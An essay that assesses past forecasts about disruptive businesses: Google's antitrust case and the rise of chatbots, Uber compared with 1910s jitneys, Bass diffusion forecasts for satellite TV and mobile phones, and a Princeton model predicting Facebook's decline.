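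Schmidt's remark that the next challenger would do something different was a much better prediction, although he was wrong about Siri, which took little business from search. The chatbots that arrived eight years later were the new kind of rival he had described.

### The Microsoft precedent in court

When the Justice Department and eleven states sued Google on 20 October 2020, their complaint accused it of using the same "playbook" as Microsoft in the 1990s. In 2001 the federal appeals court in Washington had held that Microsoft broke antitrust law by using contracts with computer makers and internet providers to cut Netscape off from users. The government argued that Google's payments to Apple, phone makers and browser companies cut rival search engines off from users in the same way. These payments reached $26.3 billion in 2021.

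Kent Walker, Google's head of legal affairs, replied the same day that this was no longer "the dial-up 1990s", when changing software might mean installing it from a CD-ROM. He said people could now switch search engines in seconds, and he was confident the court would reject the suit.

On 5 August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google was a monopolist and had broken the law to remain one. He found that its default-search contracts covered about half of all American searches, and that few people change a default, even when it is easy to do so. On Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing is the default, Bing handled about 80% of searches. That share probably overstates the effect of defaults, since people who prefer Google may also prefer Chrome, but it is still good evidence that defaults matter.

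The government's analogy rested on the Microsoft ruling, which bound Mehta because he sits in Washington, whereas New York judges could have ignored *Kelly*. The Microsoft case also predicted Google's penalty well. A trial judge ordered Microsoft to split in two in 2000, but the appeals court threw the order out and the case ended in rules about the company's conduct.

The government asked Mehta to make Google sell Chrome. On 2 September 2025 he refused, partly because the Microsoft ruling requires strong evidence that illegal conduct caused the monopoly before a court breaks up a company. He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors, but let it keep paying for default positions. In December he limited default agreements to one year. Google appealed in January 2026 and the Justice Department cross-appealed in February, so an appeals court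 could still change the liability ruling or the remedy.

### Chatbots

Mehta's remedy also depended on a forecast, which he made reluctantly. He wrote that the case required him to "gaze into a crystal ball", and that this was not a judge's strength. In 2024 he had found that chatbots had not replaced search engines. A year later he thought that chatbot companies were better placed to compete with Google than any conventional search company had been in decades, except perhaps Microsoft, so he saw less need for a drastic remedy.

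Evidence from 2025 showed a change in how people search for information but no collapse in Google's business. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified in May that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen the previous month for the first time in 22 years, which he attributed to AI. Google replied that its total searches were still growing, including those from Apple devices. Its revenue from search advertising rose from $198 billion in 2024 to about $224 billion in 2025. A study by OpenAI and academic economists found that the share of ChatGPT messages seeking information rose from 14% in mid-2024 to 24% in mid-2025.

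Market share figures are a poor guide to whether chatbots had displaced Google. StatCounter, a web analytics firm, still gave Google about 90% of the world's search traffic in 2025, but it counts only search engines, so it misses questions people ask ChatGPT instead. Google's revenue is better evidence that chatbots had not displaced it, though revenue can also rise because advertisers pay more for each click.

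| Forecast about the search market | Outcome addressed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt, 2011: Siri is a competitor to Google's search | Technology | Wrong |
| Schmidt, 2014: Google can fall as Yahoo did | Firm | Wrong so far |
| Schmidt, 2014: the next challenger will do something different | Technology | Right |
| Justice Department, 2020: Google's contracts are illegal, as Microsoft's were | Law | Right at trial; under appeal |
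| Walker, 2020: the court will reject the suit | Law | Wrong at trial; under appeal |

Google responded to chatbots by putting AI-written answers at the top of its own results. AltaVista and Yahoo had no comparable option when Google overtook them. The AI answers have unsettled the arrangement under which website owners let search engines copy their pages. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary and 15% when it did not. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, sued Google over these summaries that September. Arriba had won in 2003 partly because its search engine sent people to Kelly's website rather than away from it.

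## Uber and ride-hailing

Uber's app finds a nearby driver for anyone who wants a ride, and the company keeps a share of the fare. It started in San Francisco in 2010 with licensed limousines, and from 2013 it also let people without a taxi or limousine licence carry passengers in their own cars. Google's copying disputes went to federal judges, who could look to earlier federal rulings, but Uber's first opponents were city taxi regulators. Commentators predicting its fate therefore looked to the history of city transport as well as the internet, comparing it with the jitney, Napster and the existing taxi trade. They disagreed about whether it would survive and how large it might grow.

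### The rise and fall of the jitney

Motorists were carrying passengers along trolley routes in Los Angeles by 1911, but the jitney boom began three years later. In July 1914 a car salesman named L.R. Draper offered people waiting for the First Street trolley a ride for a nickel, then also called a "jitney". According to The Saturday Evening Post's *Will Uber Share the Jitney’s Fate?* (2015), which draws on a report from 1915, nearly a thousand drivers were doing the same by mid-November. Many men had lost their jobs in a recession and could buy a second-hand Model T Ford on easy terms. The boom peaked in June 1915 with about 62,000 jitneys in the United States, which *Competition's Moment* (Davis, 1989) compares with fewer than 4,000 in Canada.

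Jitneys were faster than streetcars, did not stop at every corner and gave everyone a seat. They often ran just ahead of a streetcar and picked up the passengers who were waiting for it.

Access Magazine explains that cities had financial reasons to protect the streetcar companies, which paid taxes and carried police officers and firefighters free. In Los Angeles, the companies also maintained at least a third of the streets along their tracks, which the mayor estimated cost more than $350,000 a year. City governments feared that jitneys would bankrupt the streetcar companies and leave unprofitable districts without service. Cities required jitney drivers to post a bond or buy insurance, keep to a fixed route and, in some places, stay off streets with tracks. Some cities made them work 12 to 16 hours a day, which excluded part-timers. According to the 1915 report, a driver probably made no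 more than $3 a day, so few could afford these costs.

Regulation was probably the main cause of the jitneys' decline, but many jitneys were also a poor business. Saltzman and Solomon, in *Jitney Operations in the United States*, describe drivers who left depreciation out of their costs, drove their Fords until they wore out and then had no money to replace them. Parts and fuel also became scarce. Within about three years, 90% of the jitneys had disappeared.

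The jitney services that survived are useful for forecasting because they show what protected a jitney. In Jersey City, Mayor Frank Hague was powerful enough to keep the street railway from having restrictive rules enforced. Drivers in St. Louis formed an association that arranged insurance and set routes, and it lasted until the public transit operator bought it out in 1965. In Kansas City, according to the Jackson County Historical Society's *From Jitneys to Lyft*, jitneys did not peak until November 1919, when more than 450 drivers carried 40,000 to 50,000 people a day. The city barred them from the streets near the railways in 1921.

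### Forecasts from the jitney

Pacific Standard's *What Uber, Lyft and Sidecar Can Learn From the Jitney Cars*, published around the end of 2012, gave the plainest warning. It retold the Los Angeles story and concluded that "if history is any guide, you can't fight City Hall". The writer was more cautious in a summary for Gizmodo, saying it was too soon to tell whether the apps would meet the same fate. The Econlib post of August 2014, which predicted that cities would repeat their treatment of the jitneys, relied on Eckert and Hilton's 1972 economic history, *The Jitneys*.

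Writers who asked why the jitneys had lost made better forecasts. Gizmodo's *Uber Is Currently Fighting The Battle That Jitneys Lost 100 Years Ago*, from 2014, noted that jitney drivers had formed only loose coalitions and had no national organisation, whereas Uber had rich investors and had just hired David Plouffe, who had managed Barack Obama's 2008 campaign. The article predicted that Uber would win and then embrace regulation to keep out newer rivals. In February 2015, the Saturday Evening Post similarly predicted that Uber was unlikely to "follow the jitneys into obscurity", mainly because Uber had capital and the jitneys never had an organisation to fight city hall.

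In February 2016, Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder and chief executive, used the story of the jitneys to make Uber's case at the TED conference in Vancouver, where Uber was still illegal (Fortune, 2016). In his talk, *Uber's plan to get more people into fewer cars*, he said that jitneys had carried 150,000 people a day in Los Angeles in 1915, almost as many as Uber did a century later. He blamed regulation for wiping them out by 1919 and forcing people to buy cars instead. With "a little smart regulation", he said, cities could now turn every car into a shared one.

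Kalanick was using the history of the jitneys to argue for a policy, and that history was weak in places. Kansas City's jitneys peaked in the year he gave for their extinction. Americans were also buying cars by the million because Ford had made them cheap. Eckert and Hilton had blamed many later failings of city transport on the suppression of jitneys, and Davis thought they might be right. But neither work shows that jitneys would have stopped the spread of the private car. The blog Taxicab Subjects (2016) added that a shared Uber ride in San Francisco cost more than twice as much as the city's surviving jitney, whose fare was tied to the bus fare.

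### How American states legalised ride-hailing

Uber and its rival Lyft usually started operating in a city and negotiated afterwards. Biber, Light and colleagues (2017) note in *Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption* that the companies were arguably breaking local rules on carrying passengers for hire until governments wrote new laws for them. Las Vegas and San Antonio banned Uber for a time, according to the Mercatus Center.

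California's utilities commission adopted the first statewide ride-hailing rules in September 2013 and created a legal category, the "transportation network company", for businesses like Uber. Colorado passed the first state statute in 2014. StateScoop (2015) reported that legislatures had passed 30 ride-hailing bills by mid-2015. The Texas A&M Transportation Institute (2016) found that about two-thirds of states had a law by early summer 2016. By June 2017, 48 states and the District of Columbia had passed some form of legislation, according to the institute's *Transportation Network Company (TNC) Legislation*.

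These laws typically required insurance, background checks on drivers and a state permit. Unlike most taxi rules, they seldom limited the number of cars or set fares. NELP's *Uber State Interference* (2018), a critical report from a workers' rights group, counted 41 states whose laws took away some or all of cities' power to set their own standards. Uber thus used regulation, which streetcar companies had used to get rid of the jitneys, to weaken city control.

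### Why the jitney precedent failed

Money is the obvious explanation for why Uber withstood regulation better than the jitneys did. When a city demanded a bond in 1915, each jitney driver had to pay for his own. Uber could buy one insurance policy for all its drivers, pay their fines and hire lobbyists in any state where it needed them. Investors also covered the ride-hailing companies' losses for years, whereas a jitney driver whose car wore out stopped working. But money was not always enough. In May 2016, Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million on a referendum in Austin, Texas, to overturn a rule requiring drivers to be fingerprinted. They lost by 56% to 44% and left the city.

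Another explanation is that Uber's users lobbied for it. *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* (Collier, Dubal and Carter, 2018) found that Uber often mobilised large numbers of riders and drivers to press for rules it could accept. In July 2015, when New York mayor Bill de Blasio wanted to cap the number of Uber's cars, the company added a "de Blasio" option to its app that showed riders a 25-minute wait. The mayor dropped the plan. Jitneys had popular support too, and a Kansas City newspaper warned that any alderman who attacked them would offend "the thousands of friends of the new service". But jitney riders had no easy way to act together, whereas Uber could reach all of its riders through their phones. However, Austin's voters also used the app, and most still sided with the city.

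Uber and Lyft returned to Austin because the Texas legislature overrode the city's rules in May 2017. New York shows what could happen without such an override. The state legalised ride-hailing outside New York City in 2017 but left the city in charge of its own cars. In August 2018, three years after de Blasio's retreat, the city council froze new licences for ride-hailing vehicles, and the city then set a minimum rate of pay for drivers. Uber had as much money as in 2015 and more riders, but it could not appeal to a friendlier government.

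State power alone would not have saved the jitneys, because states did not support them. In 1915, Washington State required jitney drivers in its larger cities to post a bond. Uber needed the support of state legislatures because it could lose in the cities, and it needed money and organised users to persuade the legislatures.

Uber also faced weaker incumbents than the jitneys had. A streetcar company was a large local taxpayer that maintained roads and served districts jitney drivers didn't want to serve. The taxi trade consisted of many small firms, and cities did not rely on them to maintain roads. Riders also had few reasons to defend them. New York had 13,605 licensed taxis in 2014, as Gurley pointed out, compared with 11,787 in 1937. Forecasters who used the jitney analogy mostly compared Uber with jitney drivers and overlooked the differences between taxi owners and streetcar companies.

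### France, Germany and the European Court of Justice

In parts of Europe, the jitney analogy was more accurate. In March 2015, a German court banned UberPop, Uber's service with unlicensed drivers, nationwide. France passed a law against such services in 2014, and taxi drivers blocked roads and attacked Uber cars in June 2015. Uber suspended UberPop in France the following month. In 2016, a Paris court fined the company €800,000, half of it suspended, and fined two of its executives.

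According to Econlib (2013), Kalanick said the question in Uber's early dispute with San Francisco was "Are we American Airlines or are we Expedia?" He decided that Uber was like Expedia, a website that sells other companies' flights, and concluded that taxi regulators had no authority over it. Uber made much the same argument in Europe, where a purely digital service has strong protection from national licensing rules. The European Court of Justice rejected the argument on 20 December 2017, in a case brought by a Barcelona taxi association. It ruled that Uber was a transport service, which each member state could regulate as one, because Uber had created a market for non-professional drivers who would not otherwise have offered rides and had decisive influence over the terms, including the maximum fare.

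Uber survived by working with licensed drivers and hire-car companies, and it still operates in both countries. Europe removed the unlicensed drivers, who most resembled jitney drivers, but kept the app and the company. *Regulating Uber* (Thelen, 2018) compared the United States, Germany and Sweden and found that Uber provoked a dispute over a different issue in each country and drew in different groups. A forecast based on American city politics therefore could not simply be applied to other countries.

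### Napster

In July 2015, TechSpective compared Uber with Napster, predicting that "ridesharing will prevail" and that the taxi industry would lose, but warning that Uber itself might not survive. The article was right about ridesharing and the taxi industry, but Uber is still the largest ride-hailing company in the United States.

Like Airbnb, Uber mostly broke local rules, which state legislatures could change, whereas Napster had faced federal copyright law. Uber's offences also cost it much less than Napster's. A city could fine a driver or impound a car, and Uber could treat these penalties as an expense.

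The article repeated an old defence of Napster, that people who used the new service might not have paid for the old one. This was true of some Uber riders, but New York's yellow taxis also lost many customers. Their trips fell from about 165 million in 2014 to about 84 million in 2019, before the pandemic.

### How large Uber could become

In the summer of 2014, Damodaran and Gurley agreed that Uber would survive but disagreed about how large it would become. Damodaran estimated the world taxi market at $100 billion by adding $20 to $25 billion for Tokyo, $14 billion for Britain, $11 billion for the United States and about $50 billion for everywhere else. He assumed the market would grow 6% a year, reaching $183 billion by 2024, and that Uber would take a tenth of it, or about $18 billion in fares. Uber would keep about $3.6 billion of those fares, and he assumed that 40% of this would eventually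 be operating profit. He calculated that the $17 billion valuation implied by investors' latest $1.2 billion investment would require a market three times as large as he estimated, or at least twice the share for Uber.

Gurley disputed both inputs. Many people he knew were already spending more than three times as much on Uber as they had on taxis and limousines, so he multiplied the taxi market by three to six, which gave $300 billion to $600 billion. He then added spending by people who might give up their cars. The world had about a billion cars, and the American Automobile Association put the cost of owning one at about $9,000 a year. He lowered this to $6,000, for a total of $6 trillion a year, and supposed that services like Uber might take 2.5% to 12.5% of it, or $150 billion to $750 billion.

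Gurley therefore put the combined market at between $450 billion and $1.3 trillion. Damodaran had in effect given Uber $10 billion of the 2014 market, and 25 times that is $250 billion in fares. To reach that figure, Uber would need 56% of a $450 billion market, or about 20% of the $1.3 trillion market that Gurley thought more likely. Gurley argued on his blog, Above the Crowd, that such shares were realistic because each new rider and driver shortens waiting times for everyone else, which attracts more of both. He did not say when this would happen. None of these numbers came from the 1980 mobile-phone forecast he had cited as a warning.

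Damodaran (2014), in *Possible, Plausible and Probable*, replied that plausible markets often fail to become probable ones. He treated the replacement of private cars as only possible and valued that chance at $2 to $3 billion. He also doubted that a large network of drivers in New York would help Uber in Miami, and imagined Uber winning San Francisco, Lyft winning Chicago and a new company winning London.

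| | Damodaran, for 2024 | Gurley, no date | Uber in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total market | $183bn | $450bn to $1.3tn | |
| Uber's fares | $18bn | $250bn | $83bn from rides |
| Uber's revenue | $3.6bn | not given | $44bn, including delivery |
| Operating margin | 40% | not given | about 6% |
| Operating profit | $1.4bn | not given | $2.8bn |

Uber's gross bookings, the total that customers pay before drivers, restaurants and others take their share, came to about $163 billion in 2024. Only the $83 billion from rides can fairly be compared with the forecasts, because Damodaran valued a car service and Gurley left deliveries out of his calculation. Ride bookings were more than four times Damodaran's forecast. Gurley's figure was three times too high for 2024, though the gap has since narrowed. eWeek's *Uber’s Stock Drops Despite Strong Q3 Earnings* gives ride bookings of $25.1 billion for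 the third quarter of 2025, or about $100 billion a year. That is as much as Damodaran estimated for all the world's taxis in 2014, and ten times the share he gave Uber.

The taxi market was thus a bad precedent for Uber's size, but Damodaran's profit estimate was much closer. Revenue was about 12 times what he had expected, while the margin was about a sixth of what he had assumed, so operating profit was only twice his figure. He had based the margin on those of successful technology companies, but Uber's costs, including insurance, were much higher relative to revenue.

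Uber's profits have since grown. Fortune (2025) reported third-quarter 2025 revenue of $13.5 billion and net income of $6.6 billion. A tax benefit accounted for $4.9 billion of that income. Operating profit, which better reflects the business's performance, was $1.1 billion. Investors valued Uber at close to $200 billion at the time.

A pessimistic forecast based on taxi history also failed. Human Transit's *Maybe Apps Are Not Transforming the Urban Transport Business* (2018) quoted an argument that taxis had never been profitable in unregulated markets, because anyone could enter and compete on price, and that Uber had not changed this. The argument looked sound for years, as Uber lost about $30 billion before its first annual operating profit in 2023. But a large network may deter new entrants more than the argument allowed for. Investors also paid for Uber's losses for long enough to outlast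 many of its competitors.

Damodaran was partly right about local winners, but the markets they won were national. Uber sold its Chinese business to Didi in 2016 and its South-East Asian business to Grab in 2018, receiving shares in the buyer each time. In the United States, it leads Lyft by a wide margin.

Car ownership has hardly changed. In June 2016, Kalanick said that people might own a car "like maybe some people own a horse" (World Economic Forum, *Uber CEO Travis Kalanick*, 2016). About 8% of American households had no car in 2023, slightly fewer than in 2016. Even if every Uber ride in 2025 had replaced a trip in a private car, $100 billion would be less than 2% of Gurley's $6 trillion, below the bottom of his range.

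### The taxi owners

New York limits the number of yellow taxis by requiring each to carry a medallion, a permit that owners can sell. A medallion cost more than $1 million in 2014. Gurley took this price as evidence that the city had too few taxis and that fares were too high. If he was right, owners stood to lose most of their investment once anyone could offer rides. By 2018 some medallions sold for less than $200,000, and hundreds of owners went bankrupt, many of them immigrant drivers who had borrowed to buy their medallions.

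Uber was only one cause of the fall in New York's taxi medallion prices. Lenders had made reckless loans that pushed prices far above what a taxi's earnings could justify, and the city had promoted medallions as a safe investment while selling them. Prices would probably have fallen without Uber, though perhaps by less. In 2021 the city agreed to guarantee restructured loans, which reduced many debts to $170,000. In 2022 Uber began listing the city's yellow taxis in its app, so some taxi drivers now get passengers through their competitor.

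Drivers who rented their cabs did not own medallions. The economists Thor Berger, Chinchih Chen and Carl Benedikt Frey estimated in 2017 that Uber's arrival in a city cut the hourly earnings of employed taxi drivers by about 10% without reducing the number of taxi drivers.

| Forecast | Outcome addressed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific Standard, about 2012: you can't fight City Hall | Law | Wrong in the United States |
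| Econlib, 2014: many cities will repeat the jitney story | Law | Wrong; several tried, but most states overrode their cities |
| Gizmodo, 2014: this time the jitneys win | Law | Right |
| Gizmodo, 2014: Uber will then embrace regulation | Law | Partly right; it sought state permits but fought caps and pay rules |
| The Saturday Evening Post, 2015: Uber is unlikely to vanish | Firm | Right |
| TechSpective, 2015: ride-sharing will prevail | Technology | Right |
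| TechSpective, 2015: Uber may not survive | Firm | Wrong, though hedged |
| TechSpective, 2015: the taxi industry will lose | Incumbents | Right |
| Damodaran, 2014: about $18 billion in fares by 2024 | Firm | Wrong; less than a quarter of the actual figure |
| Damodaran, 2014: different winners in different places | Firm | Partly right; true of countries, not of American cities |
| Gurley, 2014: perhaps $250 billion in fares | Firm | Partly right; about $100 billion a year by late 2025 |
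| Gurley, 2014: ride-hailing may replace some car ownership | Technology | Wrong so far |
| Kalanick, 2016: people will not own cars | Technology | Wrong so far |
| Argument in Human Transit, 2018: ride-hailing cannot make money | Firm | Wrong |

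## Adoption forecasts borrowed from earlier products: satellite television, mobile phones and Facebook

Gurley never said when ride-hailing would reach the size he described. A company about to build a factory or launch a satellite needs to know when its market will grow as well as how large it will become. Since the late 1960s, marketing researchers have estimated this timing by measuring how fast an earlier product spread and assuming that the new one will spread in the same way.

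### The Bass model

Frank Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, tested an equation on the sales of eleven long-lasting household goods and used it to forecast sales of colour televisions. He assumed that people become more likely to buy a product for the first time as more of the people around them own it. If F(t) is the share of all eventual buyers who have bought within t years of the launch, then

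F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

The coefficient of innovation, p, is the rate at which people buy regardless of how many others own the product, perhaps because they saw an advertisement. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how much that rate rises as more people own the product. People who have not yet bought do so at a rate of p + q × F(t) a year, where F(t) is the share of eventual buyers who have bought by time t. Multiplying F(t) by the market size, m, the number of people who will ever buy, gives the number of buyers so far.

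A 1990 review of published estimates found averages of p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, according to Albers (2004), in *Forecasting the Diffusion of an Innovation Prior to Launch*. With these values, non-owners buy at a rate of 3% a year at the launch and 22% a year once half the market has bought. Sales per year are highest at

t = ln(q/p) / (p + q) = ln(12.67) / 0.41 ≈ 6.2 years.

In a market of 10 million households, about 360,000 would own the product after one year, 3.3 million after five and 8.1 million after ten.

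The predicted timing depends heavily on which product the forecaster borrows from. The middle three rows below use values that Albers plotted to show the range of possible curves. The last row uses an example from DecisionPro's *The Bass Model*, a technical note for marketing students, about a room temperature control unit.

| p | q | Sales peak after | Share of market reached in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
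| 0.03 | 0.38 | 6.2 years | 33% |
| 0.03 | 0.20 | 8.2 years | 22% |
| 0.005 | 0.40 | 10.8 years | 8% |
| 0.005 | 0.20 | 18.0 years | 4% |
| 0.10 | 0.41 | 2.8 years | 70% |

Forecasters take p and q from the earlier product, but usually get m from surveys, population data or managers' judgement. They also have to assume that the product will succeed, because F(t) always rises towards 100%. DecisionPro warns that nearly all the published values of p and q come from successful products, so a forecast that borrows them will look favourable even for a product that fails. It advises forecasters to allow separately for the chance of failure, but admits that little is known about how failed products sell.

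Two forecasters who borrow p and q from the same earlier product could also get different curves if one has more years of data on it. Albers cites a 1997 study by Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien, which found that when further years of data raised the last observed number of adopters by 10%, the estimate of p rose by 15% on average and the estimate of q fell by 10%.

### DirecTV

DirecTV, which broadcasts television from satellites to small dishes on people's homes, sold its first system in June 1994. Two years earlier, Bass and three co-authors had forecast how many American homes would subscribe to satellite television in its first five years. They took some of their model's parameters from a survey of what potential customers said they would do, and the rest from what they called "guessing by analogy" (Bass, Gordon, Ferguson and colleagues, 2001, *DIRECTV*).

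According to Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales*, researchers asked managers whether satellite television subscriptions would grow more like sales of colour televisions in the 1960s or cable subscriptions in the 1980s, and the managers chose cable. Cable customers paid a monthly bill for more channels, as satellite customers would, whereas a colour set was one large purchase.

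A third precedent, the large backyard satellite dish, was more like the new product than either of these. People in that business extended the trend in American sales from 1980 to 1985 in a straight line and concluded that the dishes were about to take off, but the market turned out to be nearly full already.

The table compares the 1992 forecast with subscriber counts from Schaeffler's *U.S. DBS Subscriber Growth* (2000). Each year runs roughly from one summer to the next, and the totals are cumulative.

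| Year of service | Forecast subscribers | Actual subscribers | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–95 | 0.9 million | 1.1 million | −20% |
| 1995–96 | 2.3 million | 3.0 million | −25% |
| 1996–97 | 4.3 million | 5.0 million | −15% |
| 1997–98 | 6.8 million | 7.3 million | −7% |
| 1998–99 | 9.4 million | 9.9 million | −6% |

The forecasters called this "quite good", which is fair for numbers they produced two years before anyone could buy the service. The forecast covered the whole satellite industry, however, so a company using it would still have to estimate its own share. DirecTV had 1 million subscribers in 1995, according to Palkovic (2013), who testified to Congress on its behalf. It had just over 4.9 million in spring 1999, according to Next TV's *DBS Eyes Another Strong Year*. That was about half of the industry's total.

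Some media analysts did nearly as well without the model, though they had the advantage of seeing the first sales. Soon after the launch, Time's *Cable Gets Dished* reported that they expected 8 to 10 million satellite customers by 2000. The actual number was about 12 million. Tom Wolzien, an analyst at the investment firm Sanford C. Bernstein, had also seen the first sales, but he thought satellite might take 1% of cable's growth over the next five or six years. Schaeffler, whose own firm advised the satellite business, estimated that in 1999 satellite companies gained three or four subscribers for every one that cable added.

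### How large the errors usually are

DirecTV is one product with five annual observations, and earlier tests of the method were just as small. Goodwin and colleagues tested it on more products, using American sales records for consumer electronics. They fitted Bass curves to 23 products launched before 1995, such as camcorders, fax machines and CD players, and used those curves to forecast the annual sales of 21 later products, including DVD players, digital cameras and smartphones. They measured the average forecast error for each later product as a percentage of its average annual sales.

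| Where p and q came from | Average error |
|---|---|
| The new product's own sales, after the fact | 14% |
| The earlier product that worked best, chosen after the fact | 30% |
| Average of all 23 earlier products | 53% |
| Average of the five most similar products | 53% |
| Regression on product characteristics | 54% |
| Weighted average of the three most similar | 59% |
| The single most similar product | 65% |
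| One earlier product, picked at random | 69% |
| Published averages for consumer electronics (two sets) | 69% and 103% |

People who argue from precedent usually look for the most similar case. Goodwin and colleagues did this systematically by scoring products on 13 attributes, such as portability, price relative to wages, and whether people used the product for entertainment. Forecasts based on the most similar product were not significantly better than forecasts based on a random one. Averaging several products improved the forecasts much more than choosing one carefully, although most of the benefit came from the first five or six.

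One possible reason is that the researchers matched products on the wrong attributes. Their similarity score gave irrelevant attributes the same weight as those that predicted p and q in the regression. Matching by product category may not help either. Goodwin and colleagues analysed published values for 54 products in five groups, from farm equipment to consumer electronics, and found no significant difference between the groups after allowing for launch date, market size and length of record.

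The later products also had higher values of q, which means that people copied one another faster or that falling prices made it look as if they did. This increase could not have been predicted from products launched before 1995, and the regression underestimated q by 0.26 on average. The forecasts were worst for the personal video recorder, the digital successor to the VCR. Every method that drew on the study's own 23 products missed its sales by more than 100%, except when the researchers chose the source product with hindsight.

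Real forecasts would be less accurate than the table suggests, because Goodwin and colleagues took each product's market size from its actual sales. The study's errors of about 50% are still similar to those in companies' own forecasts. A 1967 study of 16 firms found an average error of 49% for new consumer products.

A borrowed adoption curve also starts at launch, so it cannot predict the launch date. Bayus (1993), in *High-Definition Television*, used the records of earlier products to assess three widely differing published forecasts for high-definition television. All three assumed that sets would go on sale in the mid-1990s, but sets did not reach American shops until 1998.

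In a review of the research, *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series*, Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva (2014) cite findings that really new household goods take off an average of ten years after launch. Bass himself advised against using his model until adoption had reached 1% to 3% of its peak, which rules out the forecasts that companies most want. In *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999) found that the longer a product had taken to get from development to the market, the lower its p and the later its peak. Forecasters know the length of that delay at launch, so they can use it to improve their early forecasts.

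### The forecast of 900,000 mobile phones

Gurley quoted a McKinsey forecast of 900,000 American mobile subscribers by 2000, when the actual number was 109 million. If the story is true, McKinsey misjudged the market size, which Goodwin and colleagues could look up for each product.

Nobody who tells the story seems to have the original forecast. Gurley acknowledges on Above the Crowd that he copied the story from an article a Twitter user had passed on. The newsletter So What? gives a different version, in which 900,000 was the forecast for the whole world, which by 1999 was adding that many subscribers every three days. *The Economist* printed the same comparison in October 1999, so this version is at least as old as the American one. It makes the error much larger, because the world had about 740 million mobile subscribers in 2000. Other retellings round the figures to 1 million and 120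 million. None of these accounts gives the title of McKinsey's report or quotes from it.

The figure of 900,000 is believable. According to a history from the Norwegian phone company Telenor, small independent firms served 80,000 American car phones in 1978, twice as many as AT&T. From that total of about 120,000, growth of a little under 10% a year would have reached 900,000 by 2000. But car phones were a misleading precedent because regulators had given them so few radio channels that the number of customers reflected the system's capacity rather than demand. A cellular network divides a city into small areas and reuses the same channels in each, so it could serve the people whom the old system had no room for.

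The forecast is better supported than the usual story about its effect, in which AT&T lost interest in mobile phones because of it, then paid $12.6 billion for the mobile company McCaw in the 1990s to get back in. The forecast did not keep AT&T from building a network, since its Chicago subsidiary opened the country's first commercial cellular service in October 1983. AT&T left the business three months later, when an antitrust settlement broke up the company and its local cellular operations went to the new regional phone companies. A low forecast may have made AT&T more willing to give them up.

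Leinster (1984) wrote in *Fortune* that the handful of existing mobile phone subscribers would grow to nearly a million by 1990, and presented this as a cautious figure. There were about 5 million in 1990. RCR Wireless reports that the industry passed 1 million subscribers less than four years after its launch, 13 million after a decade and 60 million by its fifteenth year.

Even with the correct market size, the Bass model would have overestimated the early adoption of mobile phones. A forecaster in 1983 who knew that 109 million people would subscribe, and who used the average values of p and q, would have predicted about 25 million subscribers after four years and 89 million after ten. The actual figures were about 1 million and 13 million. Mobile phones started slowly, as products with a long development usually do (Bell engineers had proposed the cellular idea in 1947). They were also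 too expensive for most people. In 1984 a phone cost $2,500, or $4,000 for a portable one.

The German operator T-Mobile also misjudged the size of the market. Albers recalls that it expected to sell phones only to busy business people, but later found millions of customers among teenagers with plenty of time. He thinks a survey would not have caught this mistake, because people cannot say how they would use something they have never had.

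### Facebook and MySpace

The Bass model does not account for people who stop using a product. In *Epidemiological modeling of online social network dynamics* (2014), the Princeton engineers John Cannarella and Joshua Spechler modeled the rise and fall of MySpace as an epidemic to forecast when Facebook would decline the same way. MySpace, a social network founded in 2003, had 75.9 million American visitors a month at its peak in 2008 and had almost vanished by 2011. News Corp bought it for $580 million and sold it for $35 million.

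They started from a standard model of disease, which divides a population of N people into the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the recovered (R). In their version, S stands for people who might join a network, I for its users, and R for people who have left or refuse to join. Infected people normally recover at their own pace. Cannarella and Spechler thought that users leave because their friends have left, so they made recovery contagious too. The number of users then changes at the rate

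dI/dt = βIS/N − νIR/N = (I/N)(βS − νR)

where β is the rate at which people join and ν the rate at which they leave. The network grows while βS is larger than νR. But S can only fall and R can only rise, so if even one person resists at the start, growth eventually turns into decline and never recovers. Cannarella and Spechler acknowledged that their model makes every social network decline in the end. The data could only affect the date.

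They used the number of Google searches for each network's name as data, since user figures were hard to get. Their equation fitted the searches for "MySpace" with about 75% less squared error than the standard disease model, though it had one more number to adjust. They then fitted it to searches for "Facebook", which had been falling for about a year. In the best fit, Facebook shrank to 20% of its peak by around the start of 2015. Curves that fitted up to 15% worse gave dates from July 2014 to February 2016, and they concluded that Facebook would lose 80% of its users between 2015 and 2017.

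This forecast was based on very little evidence. The shape of the decline came from MySpace, but its speed came from one year of Facebook searches. The best fit had a leaving rate nearly twice that of MySpace. Cannarella and Spechler also reduced every figure after early October 2012 by about a fifth, because searches had suddenly jumped and they suspected a change at Google. They noted that without the data after 2012, the model would also have been consistent with Facebook staying the same size permanently.

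Facebook's data scientists replied within days with a parody. Using the same sort of evidence, they found that Princeton was losing ground in search results and "likes", and forecast that the university would lose half its students by 2018 and the rest by 2021. They also noted that searches for "air" were falling and predicted that no air would be left by 2060.

The joke was aimed at the use of searches to measure users, and the user numbers bore it out.

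| December | Facebook's monthly users |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 1.23 billion |
| 2014 | 1.39 billion |
| 2015 | 1.59 billion |
| 2016 | 1.86 billion |
| 2017 | 2.13 billion |

A loss of 80% would have left about 250 million. Facebook passed 3 billion in 2023.

Searches were a good measure of MySpace use because people mostly reached the site by typing its name into a computer. By the end of 2013, 945 million people a month were using Facebook on phones, where they could open the app without searching for it. Cannarella and Spechler's check on MySpace could not have revealed this problem, because MySpace collapsed before most people had smartphones.

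The two networks also faced different competition. People who left MySpace could go to Facebook, which overtook it in worldwide traffic in 2008. In 2014 Facebook had no rival of comparable size, and it had been buying the most likely challengers. It had bought Instagram in 2012 and agreed to buy WhatsApp a month after the Princeton paper appeared. The model had no term for competitors, so it could not account for this difference.

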